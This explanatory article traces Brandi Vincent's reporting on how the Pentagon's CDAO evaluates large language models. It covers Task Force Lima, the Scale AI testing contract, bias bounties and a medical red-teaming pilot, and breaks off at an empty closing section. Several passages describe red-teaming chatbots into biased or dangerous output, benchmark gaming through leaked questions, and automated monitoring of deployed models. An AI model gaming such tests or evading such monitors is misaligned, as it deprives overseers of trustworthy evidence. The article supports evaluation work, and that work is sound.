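# Brandi Vincent's reporting on how the Pentagon tests AI

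## What did Vincent report on, and why did the Pentagon need new ways to test AI?

Brandi Vincent is a senior reporter at DefenseScoop, a trade news site that covers US military technology. According to her DefenseScoop biography, she covers disruptive technologies and the policies that affect the Pentagon and military personnel. She previously produced a documentary and worked at Nextgov, Snapchat and NBC. In 2024 she won the Best New Journalist prize at the Defence Media Awards. Since 2023, some of her reporting has followed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, as it tried to find out whether the military could trust large language models, programs that generate text in reply to written prompts.

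Much of Vincent's reporting came from interviews with the officials in charge. Department spokespeople supplied other material in writing, and companies supplied some too. For DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating* (2024), about a contract to design tests for language models, she used a statement that Scale AI gave the site exclusively. These sources are good evidence of what the department planned and how its officials reasoned, but weaker evidence of how well any model worked, because the people speaking ran the programmes or had sold their services to them.

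Her access also narrowed. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024) reports that, as of October 2024, Pentagon spokespeople had not granted an interview since August with the officer who led the department's work on generative AI. They replied by email but did not directly address her questions about the status of the officer's final report.

Vincent and Jon Harper, DefenseScoop's editor-in-chief, both covered the subject for the site. DefenseScoop lists five stories by Vincent about that officer and his team, published between September 2023 and April 2024. She also wrote the Scale AI and October 2024 stories, and *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025), about an exercise in military medicine. Harper covered the CDAO's "bias bounties", contests that pay outsiders for showing bias in an AI system. Harper (2023),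 in *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI bias bounty programs*, reported the call for vendors in July 2023, and DefenseScoop ran his story on the opening of the public contest on 29 January 2024. No bounty story by Vincent has turned up, and her author pages from the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2024 list none.

### The CDAO and the terms it uses

The CDAO began operating in June 2022 to speed up the military's use of data, analytics and AI, according to a department release that MilitarySpot reposted. Craig Martell, a former head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, ran it in 2023, and Cameron Stanley is now its chief. "We're not here to build models. We're here to operationalize them," one of its officers told Vincent in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (2023). Testing is central to the office's work because it mostly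 uses models built by others and has to judge them largely by their behaviour.

Test and evaluation is how the military measures whether a system works safely and reliably, before and after fielding it. In her Scale AI story, Vincent explained it using the example of an image classifier, a program that tells pictures of dogs and cats from pictures of other things. An engineer trains the program on millions of pictures but holds back a varied set for testing. The engineer then runs the program on that set, compares its answers with the ground truth (the answers people accept as correct) and calculates how often it fails.

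AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will perform as intended within acceptable risk. Testing supplies only part of that evidence. For example, a hospital that wanted software to summarise patients' notes might ask for test scores, a list of the software's known failures and a rule about which staff member checks each summary.

Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary or a difficult user would, to find how it fails. For example, a doctor might invent a patient with an unusual combination of drugs and press a medical chatbot until it gives dangerous advice.

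The CDAO uses "bias" to mean systematic errors that an AI system makes because of incorrect assumptions. For example, a chatbot shows bias if it repeatedly, not just once, recommends urgent care for a man with chest pain but rest for a woman with the same symptoms and history.

The dogs-and-cats method depends on each picture having one correct label. A summary of a report has no such label, since two people can write different summaries that are both good, and a fluent summary can be wrong. This is the main technical reason the department could not simply reuse its older tests. Vincent made the same point, writing that language models lack the same level of ground truth.

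### Task Force Lima

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up a team within the CDAO to deal with generative AI on 10 August 2023, in a memorandum titled *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She called it Task Force Lima, after the military's code word for the letter L, which here stood for large language model. Its commander, Navy Capt. M. Xavier Lugo, was a 28-year officer from the Supply Corps with a degree in mechanical engineering and further training in operations research. He had about 18 months to complete the team's work.

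In his first interview with Vincent, in September 2023, Lugo said the mission was to "develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor" generative AI for the whole department. He wanted experiments before deciding whether the department should adopt it. "Our mind is not necessarily made up yet," he told her. He was also asking companies and universities for help with gaps in the technology, and gave the example of hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements that have no basis in real data or events. Lugo wanted to know how to prevent hallucination and how to measure it. Without a measure, the department could not tell whether a supplier's fix had worked or whether one model was safer than another.

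Vincent's second long interview, *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* (DefenseScoop, 6 November 2023), described the plan in more detail. In the "learn phase", the team asked every part of the department what it was doing, or wanted to do, with generative AI, and received about 180 proposed uses. In the "accelerate phase", Lugo's team would join units that had already begun work and collect what it needed to write test-and-evaluation frameworks, risk assessments and methods for reducing harm. In the "guide phase", it would compile the results for the CDAO Council, which could turn them into policy.

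Lugo told Vincent that he still preferred "low-risk mission areas". One project already under way would let personnel query the military's huge stock of policies and manuals, for instance about a human resources procedure. Most requests seem to have been similarly modest. In February 2024 Lugo told an audience at the CDAO's symposium that roughly 60% of the proposed uses were only requests for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. By April the list of proposed uses had grown to nearly 230, and Lugo was planning closed "sandboxes" where staff could try approved tools on real department data, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*.

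The task force had little formal power. Lugo led a core team of about 15 people, with close to 500 contacts elsewhere in the department. The team could draft and recommend guidance on the use of generative AI, but he had no authority to publish it. CDAO leaders had approved the team's interim guidance, but its classification level kept it from circulating widely. The armed services could also set stricter rules, as Vincent reported again three days later in a story on the interim guidance. The Navy had issued its own guardrails in September 2023, and the Space Force then temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT, citing data security. Lugo said he had known of the Space Force's decision in advance and had no reason to change it.

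Under this arrangement, the team's influence depended on whether other offices found its methods useful. A common way to decide when a model was good enough for a job would have helped those offices a good deal, and CDAO leaders had asked Lugo for one.

### Acceptability criteria and the maturity model

The idea predated the task force. Three days before Hicks signed her memorandum, Martell said in a television interview that his office was responsible for laying out use cases and "acceptability conditions" for them. Task Force Lima later quoted the remark in its briefing slides. Lugo's version combined acceptability criteria, which set the level of performance that a particular use requires, with a maturity model, which grades how far a given AI model has developed the capability that the use depends on.

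Lugo explained the two ideas to Vincent by comparing AI models to self-driving cars. A car may be mature enough to drive itself along a dry, well-marked motorway but not along a mountain road in snow, so whether it is "safe" depends on the road. In this comparison, the road conditions are the acceptability criteria, and the car's maturity is the model's ability to meet them.

Lugo mentioned summarisation as a capability that would need "a particular value", though he gave Vincent no figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters wants summaries of maintenance reports and will act on them without opening the originals. It requires at least 98% of the summaries to include every safety warning and deadline. Specialists list the warnings and deadlines in 200 reports that the model has not seen. The model summarises the reports, and reviewers check the summaries against the lists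 and find that 180 are complete. That is 90%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, so the model falls short.

Now suppose a second office wants summaries only to decide which reports its staff should read first, and asks for 80%. The same model's score is good enough there. A general ranking of models would not show that the two offices have different requirements, and a department-wide ban or approval would be wrong for one of them.

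The hard part is choosing what to measure. Lugo gave his symposium audience the example of a tool that summarises a day's email but leaves out the one message ordering the reader to a meeting with the boss. Every sentence in that summary could be true, so it could pass a test that scored only factual accuracy. The criteria for summarisation therefore need to cover omissions as well as invented facts.

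Lugo told Vincent in April 2024 that a language model could get through thousands of documents far faster than a young officer, and added, "Now, the problem is the quality of the output." He relied on the obvious safeguard, which is to have people check the output. How much work that takes depends on the type of error. A reviewer can look up a doubtful statement in the source, but the only sure way to notice a missing one is to read the source, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Lugo also worried that, although the department could call on experts to check the output for now, it might not have them in a generation or two if people stopped learning by doing the work themselves.

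The comparison with cars is weakest when testers have to specify the conditions in which a system will operate. Engineers can list weather, lighting and lane markings in advance, but chatbot users can type anything, and a unit that adopted a tool for personnel questions may soon be using it for legal ones. Acceptability criteria therefore work best for narrow jobs with a consistent kind of input, which may be another reason to start with low-risk uses, as Lugo wanted.

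### Hicks's judgement of November 2023

Four days before Vincent's second long interview with Lugo appeared, Hicks gave a press briefing on the department's new AI strategy. At the briefing, Vincent asked her about the military's goal of being "AI-ready" by 2025, as Vincent recounted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). Hicks told reporters that most commercially available systems built on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", and that they had to comply before they could be used responsibly in operations. Breaking Defense's *DoD releases new AI adoption strategy building on industry advancements* (2023) lists the five principles the department had adopted: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

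In the same remarks, Hicks cited the 180-odd uses where such tools could help under supervision, including debugging software and speeding up battle damage assessments. Some parts of the department had adapted their own models using department data, and she thought a few of these might make fewer factual errors than public tools, partly because developers could design them to cite their sources. She added that the department had "much more evaluating to do".

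Martell had said at the time that any component could use whichever AI pipeline it needed, provided it followed the department's rules of behaviour. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* presented Hicks's remark as an admission that this decentralisation would make standards harder to enforce. The concern is reasonable, but her remark was about the products on sale and did not mention who chose them.

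Hicks's judgement covered the commercial systems of late 2023, and Vincent named no product or test result that supported it. Thirteen months later, the department was setting up an office to speed the most capable general-purpose models into use, as the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* describes. For the history of testing, the standard Hicks applied is the more lasting part of her statement. An official needs a failure rate for a stated task to show that a model is "reliable" and a test for bias to show that it is "equitable". Hicks also said at the briefing that "safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Department of Defense, 2023).

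Task Force Lima closed in December 2024 on the CDAO's own recommendation. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* still listed "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical problems of generative AI, alongside hallucinations, security weaknesses and the difficulty of explaining a model's output. The office advised the department to place test teams inside its pilot projects and watch for better methods. The summary contains no acceptability criterion for document summarisation or any other use.

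## How was a language model to be tested for military use?

On 20 February 2024, Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for AI developers and evaluates their models, announced a one-year contract to build the CDAO a framework for testing language models. Task Force Lima still had no agreed way to measure whether a model was good enough for any of its proposed uses. Vincent's story in DefenseScoop describes the planned method in more detail than the company's announcement, and she uses an example about dogs and cats to explain the older method.

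### Scoring an image classifier

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer tests the classifier on 1,000 held-back pictures, and its answers disagree with people's labels on 50 of them. The failure rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

Vincent wrote that experts assess the evaluation dataset against "the test set, or 'ground truth'", which makes one dataset and its answer key sound like two datasets. The 1,000 pictures are the holdout dataset, which is kept out of training, and their 1,000 labels are the ground truth. Either can go wrong without the other. If the pictures leak into the training data, the classifier may score well because it was trained on them. If 10 of the 50 disagreements come from pictures that people labelled wrongly, only the other 40 are the classifier's mistakes.

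The error rate also depends on which pictures are in the test. Suppose 100 of them show animals at night, and these account for 30 of the 50 errors. The classifier then fails on 30% of night pictures and about 2% of the rest, so the overall error rate of 5% would badly mislead anyone planning to use it after dark.

### Why the same method fails for text

Vincent gave the example of a language model that produces five different responses to a prompt. She wrote that all five might be broadly accurate, but that differences in sentence structure could change what each one means. Suppose an officer has written the reference answer "The patrol withdrew before the artillery fired", and a model produces the five answers below.

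| Model's answer | Reference words it contains | Same meaning as the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the artillery fired, the patrol withdrew. | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| The artillery fired before the patrol withdrew. | 7 of 7 | No, it reverses the order |
| The artillery fired after the patrol withdrew. | 6 of 7 | Yes |
| The patrol withdrew and the artillery fired. | 6 of 7 | No, it leaves the order unclear |
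| Troops had pulled back by the time the guns opened up. | 2 of 7 | Yes |

A test that demanded an exact match would fail all five answers, although three are right. Counting shared words would also misgrade them, giving full marks to the answer that puts the patrol under its own side's fire and the lowest mark to a correct paraphrase. The simplest form of ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts shared words. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) surveyed ROUGE and other metrics for the Naval Postgraduate School in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*. More elaborate metrics compare sequences of words or numerical representations of their meaning. They would tell some of these answers apart, but they still measure resemblance to a reference, and a wrong answer can resemble it closely.

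A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Testers can reduce this by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, but they then need to test at the setting people will use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest giving a model the same performance report on an employee several times and checking that it extracts the same name and manager's feedback each time.

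Scale AI had reached a similar view of the problem before it won the contract. Its *Test and Evaluation Vision*, published in 2023, argued that automatic scoring of language had improved, but that human experts with good writing skills and knowledge of the subject still made the best overall judgements of quality.

### The planned method, from prompts to warning signals

Under the plan Vincent described, experts inside the department would help write pairs of prompts and responses to serve as the answer key. Layers of reviewers would check them until each response was as good as one would expect from a human in the military. One intended use of the models was organising the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or operation. For example, a sergeant might write a prompt asking for the recurring faults in a dozen reports, along with an answer that lists four.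 A second reader might find a fifth, and a senior reviewer would decide whether it counts as recurring. The testers would then have an agreed answer, which is weaker than the ground truth for a photograph of a dog. If the reviewers often disagree, a model's score on those questions will mean little.

Scale AI would then keep the finished pairs as a holdout dataset. Secrecy is especially important for commercial language models because a buyer usually cannot check whether their training data contains the questions. Civilian testers such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) take the same precaution. In July 2026, NIST began its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment.

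Next, the testers would score existing models on the held-out questions, which would cover world knowledge, truthfulness and other topics relevant to the department. They would record the results on model cards, short documents that describe the uses a model suits and how well it performs. A useful card might record that a model found 92% of the recurring faults in ordinary Army reports but only 70% in heavily abbreviated ones, and that nobody had tried it on legal documents. (The figures are invented.)

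Officials wanted to automate as much of the testing as possible, to get a quick, rough idea of where each new model worked best and where it would probably start to fail. Automation is hard to combine with expert judgement. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but to mark a summary it needs either one of the crude measures above or a second AI model, whose marking someone then has to check against that of humans. Vincent's story does not explain how Scale AI meant to do this.

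In the last and most ambitious step, models in use would eventually alert CDAO officials when they began to stray from the domains in which they had passed tests. Scale AI's 2023 paper describes a version in which software reviews all of a model's responses, or a rolling sample, and passes anomalies to an expert, who can add them to later tests. Such a monitor should catch garbled or unusual output, but it is less likely to catch a personnel chatbot's fluent but wrong answer to a legal question, since the question and the answer may both look ordinary.

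### What came of the contract

Vincent quoted only Scale AI and its founder, Alexandr Wang, in her story. In its public announcement, Scale AI made the same promises and added that it would build the benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, into its own testing platform. The announcement does not mention holdout datasets, model cards or warning signals, and Vincent did not name her source for those details. Demarest (2024), reporting the contract for the trade site C4ISRNET, confirmed that Scale AI would produce benchmarks and noted that the announcement did not give the contract's dollar value. In 2022, the company won an agreement worth nearly $250 million to offer its technology to federal agencies.

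Scale AI also had a commercial interest in the results. Its announcement named OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that relied on it, and their models were among those the department was most likely to test. It also sold finished AI applications to government agencies. These interests are a good reason for the department to own the questions and the scoring rules, though they don't show that the tests were unfair. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, treats the contract as a promising pilot and recommends that the department take over the lead from vendors. The memo cites no results from the contract.

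Neither the CDAO nor Scale AI appears to have published a benchmark, a score or a model card from the work. They had good reason to keep the questions secret, since publishing them would spoil the test. But a failure rate for each type of task would reveal much less, and outsiders would need at least that to judge whether the method worked.

### The CDAO's own frameworks and tools

The CDAO was also developing its own guidance and software. In February 2024, its staff presented four testing frameworks in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The staff aimed to get testers with no AI expertise about 80 to 90% of the way to a solution.

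- **Model testing** examines the AI model and its data.
- **Systems-integration testing** checks that the model works reliably and securely as part of a larger system.
- **Human-systems-integration testing** examines whether the system helps people to understand their situation, make informed decisions and carry out their missions.
- **Operational testing** puts the system through representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries.

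A program that summarises maintenance reports could pass the first test and fail any of the others. Its summaries might include every safety warning in the text it receives, but the surrounding software might cut off long reports before they reach it. Mechanics might trust the summaries so much that they stop opening the originals. In a field workshop, the network might be too slow for anyone to use the program. Scale AI's contract dealt mainly with the first kind of test, although the company also promised to collect feedback from users.

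The office's shared software for model testing, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), began with images. In November 2022 the CDAO asked companies for prototypes to test programs that classify images or find objects in them. The call, which the trade site Intelligence Community News reprinted as *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, excluded language processing and the other three kinds of testing. Images were still the first priority in February 2024. CDAO staff said they had started with model testing because the same tools could serve many missions, whereas the later stages required knowledge of each mission.

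Many of the tools suit the dogs-and-cats problem well. One divides a dataset into training and test portions without neglecting subgroups, such as the night pictures in the earlier example. Another looks for labels that people may have got wrong, and a third alters images to imitate realistic operating conditions. Drawing on their experience of helping military programmes, the staff warned that testers would "almost certainly" split their data wrongly the first time and should save some for later, and that their first choice of metrics would be wrong too. They added that generative AI had made it even more important to test the person and the system together.

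In July 2026 the CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered JATIC and the four frameworks as its main resources. It listed no set of benchmarks for language models.

### Sandboxes and better brakes

When Task Force Lima closed in December 2024, the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to speed up the delivery of frontier models, the most capable models. The Defense Innovation Unit is a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that works with commercial technology companies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported a budget of about $100 million for the cell's first efforts. Of that, $40 million would go to small-business contracts, $35 million to four pilot projects, and $5 million to quick experiments with users.

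The remaining $20 million was for computing power and for sandboxes like those Lugo had been planning. The department planned one sandbox each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, its main cloud providers. Two were due in mid-January 2025 and the other two by the summer. Testers who use a sandbox still have to supply the test questions and the passing score.

Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told reporters that testing would help the department move quickly. She called this a "better brakes make faster trains" approach. The office would test a technology and repeat the process until it was reliable enough to deploy. She said responsible AI meant that models do what their users want and don't do what their users don't want. The required reliability would vary by use, much as Lugo had proposed with his acceptability criteria.

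The argument is a good one, provided the office knows a model's limits. A driver who knows the stopping distance can safely go faster, and an office that can find a model's faults in a week can try more models. Plumb said the department had "a specific set of standards" for generative AI, but she gave no failure rate or pass mark for any use. The pilots were also to run in 90-day increments, which left little time to write questions, put them through several layers of review and then test a model on them.

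### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked companies for a common testing system under a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, they wanted a set of government benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", software that gives any company's model the same tasks under the same conditions and scores and reports the results. The system had to work on unclassified and classified networks, including ones with no outside connection. It also had to assess new models automatically as they came out, run automated red-teaming and simulate a failing network.

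The officials also asked for "gaming resistance." A company can game a benchmark by training its model on leaked questions or tuning it to whatever the scoring program rewards. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the officials also ruled out any built-in advantage for particular vendors or designs.

Much of this resembles what Scale AI had promised two years earlier, including benchmarks for military tasks and automatic testing of new models. The request suggests that in early 2026 the department still lacked a common, vendor-neutral way to compare models. The earlier work did not necessarily fail, since Scale AI may have delivered something useful that was too narrow, too secret or too closely tied to its own platform for other agencies to share. Companies had until 24 March to respond, and no award appears to have become public since.

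### What a benchmark score can show about a mission

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that the shortage extends beyond the Pentagon. They searched a large public repository of research papers and found that the number of studies of benchmarks for language models had grown from 54 to 8,208 between 2022 and 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. Jensen and Atalan also criticise the CDAO's testing guidelines for lacking an active repository of benchmarks based on military work.

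The 2% figure comes from what CSIS calls a simple search, which covered only public research. Any classified test sets, possibly including Scale AI's, would not appear in it. Two per cent of 8,208 is about 160 studies, so the more serious problem may be their narrow range of subjects. CSIS was proposing its own defence benchmarking project in the same article, which gave it a reason to stress the gap. Its point about the missing repository is easier to confirm, given the resources on the CDAO's page.

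More benchmarks would not settle what a score means. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that benchmarks hold conditions fixed so that models can be compared, and therefore usually leave out the setting in which people will use the model. They describe an agency buying small drones to search disaster sites, each with an onboard language model that turns operators' text messages into flight commands. The agency would learn little from a general benchmark such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, about whether the drone can interpret an instruction to "make a left turn" after 50 feet, refuses to fly through debris or responds quickly enough, so it has to test those things itself.

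A bad score is therefore often more useful than a good one. A model that fails simple questions about after-action reports is probably unfit to summarise them, if the testers gave it sensible instructions. Passing shows only that the model can do the task in test conditions.

CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI, to learn whether a model helps with the mission. The MYSTIC DEPOT request included a similar comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together. How well they do together can be hard to predict from how each does alone. The FAS memo cites an air-combat programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which expert test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

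Too much trust can do as much damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts working alone find 90 of 100 urgent items in a pile of reports and take an hour. The model alone finds 92 in a minute. Analysts using the model take 20 minutes but find only 85, fewer than either finds alone, because they skim its summaries and dismiss some items that the full reports show are urgent. Whether the headquarters should still adopt the model depends on how much harm missing five more items would do and what the analysts could do with the 40 minutes they save.

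## What did the bias bounty and the medical red-teaming exercise find?

Benchmarks cover only the questions their writers thought to include. In 2024 the CDAO also gave chatbots to large groups of people and collected the problems they found. Members of the public competed for prizes in a bias bounty that winter, and military health workers joined a red-teaming exercise in the autumn. The health workers produced more than 800 findings, which appears to be the only count of results the CDAO has published from either exercise.

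### The public bounty

According to Harper, the CDAO sought a vendor in July 2023 to recruit and vet the researchers, judge their entries and suggest ways to reduce the biases they found. The vendor would also give the department the tools to run its own bounties.

The office announced two bounties and opened the first to the public from 29 January to 27 February 2024. The official announcement, *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), lists the office's partners as ConductorAI-Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI. ConductorAI is a software firm, and Bugcrowd runs contests in which outside hackers look for security flaws. The contest began with open-source chatbots, and entrants did not need to know how to code. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* reports that they competed for shares of $24,000 in prize money.

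Matthew Johnson, then acting chief of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, said his team wanted the department's AI systems, and the contexts they run in, to be "safe, secure, reliable, and bias free". Martell said the outcome "could powerfully impact future DoD AI policies and adoption". The department committed to less in the announcement, which said it "may consider" the results as a basis for research, best practices and policy recommendations.

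The contest's stated goal was to identify unknown areas of risk in language models, but its scope was narrower. In their brief to entrants, the organisers used what they called the legal notion of bias, meaning a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects, such as people of a particular race, sex or age. The CDAO's own definition is broader. If a chatbot treated every soldier as fit and so gave bad advice to injured soldiers, that systematic error would count as bias under the CDAO's definition. To win any money for finding it, an entrant would have had to show that it disproportionately affected a protected group.

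### How entries earned points

The contest's winner, a security researcher at GitHub who writes as securingdev, described the process in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Entrants typed plausible military requests into a chat window connected to an open-source model. When an answer favoured or disadvantaged a protected group, they pressed a button to report it. Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce the fault and gave it a priority, and ConductorAI scored it against a rubric. The client, presumably the CDAO, could still decide that the answer was not biased.

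The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went on to a final round, where the top three won most of the prize money. If all 35 places filled, the qualifying round alone produced at least 175 valid findings. Participants could have found that many in either a mildly or a severely biased model, though they would have found them sooner in the severely biased one.

According to securingdev, the organisers began with no taxonomy of biases and no clear guidelines for deciding what counted. They rejected some early entries because the model's output contained hedges such as "may" or "likely". About a dozen others lost their standing after securingdev asked for their priority to be corrected. ConductorAI then changed some of the rules before the final round. This is one contestant's account, but securingdev won and so had less reason than most to complain about the judging. The post also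 thanks the organisers for attempting something new.

One of the winner's arguments shows why bias is hard to prove. Ten times in a row, the model chose the same three people from a list of five. The post puts the odds of that happening by chance at less than 0.06%, but they are actually one in a billion, because there are ten possible trios and nine further random choices would all have to match the first.

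However, repetition shows only that the choice was not random. A model at a low temperature will usually repeat its choice, even if it chooses people by experience or by their place on the list. To show bias, a tester has to change the protected characteristic, keep everything else the same and see whether the choice changes. The winner reports moving towards this kind of test as the contest went on. The entries pointed to several recurring patterns, including a tendency to associate men with leadership and women with human resources work.

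### The results and the second bounty

Neither the CDAO nor its contractors appear to have published the results. The CDAO's list of press releases up to July 2024 includes the launch but no outcome. Bugcrowd published an announcement to launch a commercial service that pays hackers to look for bias in customers' AI applications. In it, ConductorAI's founder, Zach Long, called the partnership "highly successful", and Bugcrowd said the work had included deciding how to classify biases by severity and how to detect them. The announcement doesn't include the number of entrants or valid findings. The winner's post mentions that one person submitted 150 findings, but not how many the judges accepted.

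The CDAO had said that a second bounty would "soon follow", but no announcement of one has turned up. In January 2025 the office mentioned only one earlier exercise with a cash bounty and dated it to the spring of 2024, probably referring loosely to the contest that ended in February. Fox's report for Healthcare IT News, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, also identified the earlier bounty as the one on open-source chatbots.

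The medical exercise may have taken the second bounty's place, though no official seems to have confirmed this. BiasBounty.AI was the web address of Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit whose founders, Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams, had run a bias bounty at Twitter, according to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*. The nonprofit later became Humane Intelligence, according to its *Our History & Milestones*, and ran the medical exercise under that name. The CDAO had also described only the first bounty as public, and the medical exercise was open only to military health staff.

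### The medical exercise

The CDAO announced the exercise on 2 January 2025 as a pilot of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program (CAIRT). Participants tried three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes for doctors and giving medical advice through a chatbot. By January 2024 the military health system had already counted more than 120 active AI projects, including some that helped staff to review clinical notes, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

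Vincent's DefenseScoop story of 3 January combined the release *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (CDAO, 2025) with answers from a department spokesperson. The table uses the text of the release to separate the two.

| Subject | The CDAO's release | The spokesperson's answers to Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 200, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services | Volunteers who had expressed interest; the team kept them anonymous |
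| Test material | Two "prospective" uses | Simulated situations with fictional cases |
| Models | Three popular language models | Names withheld, because the team had masked them |
| Findings | More than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases | Some showed "bias related to demographics" |
| Next steps | Benchmark datasets and lessons for policy | A playbook for other parts of the department |

The remark about demographics is the only official description of what the participants found. The spokesperson did not tell Vincent which groups the bias affected, whether it appeared in the summaries or the advice, or how much harm it might do. Vincent also asked Humane Intelligence for comment, but her story contains no reply.

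A civilian study gives an example of such bias. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, asked a model to write the history of a fictional patient's illness, and it added an unrequested social history. The model invented a supportive family and a job as a teacher when the patient was white, but a divorce, strained relations with relatives and a love of basketball when the patient was Black. A doctor who read only the finished note might take these details as fact.

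The spokesperson said the team had designed the exercise to minimise selection bias, but the participants were volunteers, and people who are curious about AI, or suspicious of it, are probably more likely to sign up. This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to estimate how often an ordinary clinic would run into faults, though not much of one if the aim is to find as many kinds of fault as possible.

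### Why 800 findings is not a failure rate

The CDAO did not say how many attempts the testers made, so a failure rate can't be calculated. If each of the 200 people had 20 exchanges with the models, the 800 findings came from 4,000 exchanges, a rate of about 20%. If each had 200 exchanges, the rate was about 2%. The published figures are consistent with both rates, and a hospital might reject a tool that failed 20% of the time but try one that failed 2% of the time.

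Even with the total, the 800 findings would be hard to interpret. Several people may have reported the same fault, and one prompt put to all three models could have produced three findings. A clumsy phrase and a missed drug allergy might each count as one. The release does not break the findings down by model, use or severity. It also does not indicate whether anyone checked them, as Bugcrowd's staff did in the bounty.

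Participants were also trying to make the models fail. A nurse asking routine questions would probably run into fewer faults, but she might also notice a smaller share of them.

The 80 participants in Chang and colleagues' study included clinicians, students and engineers. Four versions of ChatGPT, one of them tested after the event, answered the 376 prompts, and six medically trained reviewers examined the results. Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. The rate ranged from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5, and was 22.7% for summarising text. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, and a third showed bias. The 20% rate shouldn't be expected in a clinic, because the participants set out to stress the models, which are now well out of date. But readers can see what the researchers counted, compare the versions and run the published prompts on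 a newer model.

The instructions to participants matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues ran simulations with AI agents as the attackers and changed only the instructions (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026). They found that some features of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. They call results reported without the instructions "uninterpretable", which is fair for a total such as 800, because different instructions might have doubled or halved it. The word is too strong for a single documented fault, which is still a fault whatever led the tester to look for it. The spokesperson told Vincent that participants had received "clear instructions", but the department does not seem to have published them.

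Some coverage made the findings sound more certain than they were. The release referred to "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases". Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) kept the word "potential" in its headline, but CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) dropped it. Perez's report for the trade site MeriTalk opened with "more than 800 vulnerabilities", although she quoted the full phrase further down. Vincent accurately wrote of "hundreds of possible vulnerabilities".

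### Two details in Vincent's story

Vincent's story differs from the official release on which memo defines "covered AI". Officials wrote in the release that if the two uses turned out to be "covered AI" under M-24-10, a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), they would follow all the required risk management practices. Vincent attributed the definition to "the recent White House national security memo", a separate document that the CDAO cites by its full title in the Task Force Lima summary. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold the department to its promise, because the OMB memo did not apply to national security systems.

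She also wrote that the team had taken steps to protect service members' privacy "while using applicable clinical records", which suggests that participants worked with real patients' files. But the spokesperson she quotes later in the story said the instructions ensured "the use of fictional cases rather than actual patient data". The privacy measures the spokesperson described protected the clinicians and analysts who took part. The quotation is the better evidence, and Vincent may have meant invented records.

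Fictional cases were a sensible choice for a pilot because nobody had to put a patient's file into a commercial model, but they may have made the summarising task easier. Real notes are full of abbreviations, text copied from earlier visits and contradictory entries, and a clinician inventing a case in a few minutes is unlikely to reproduce all of that.

### The masked models

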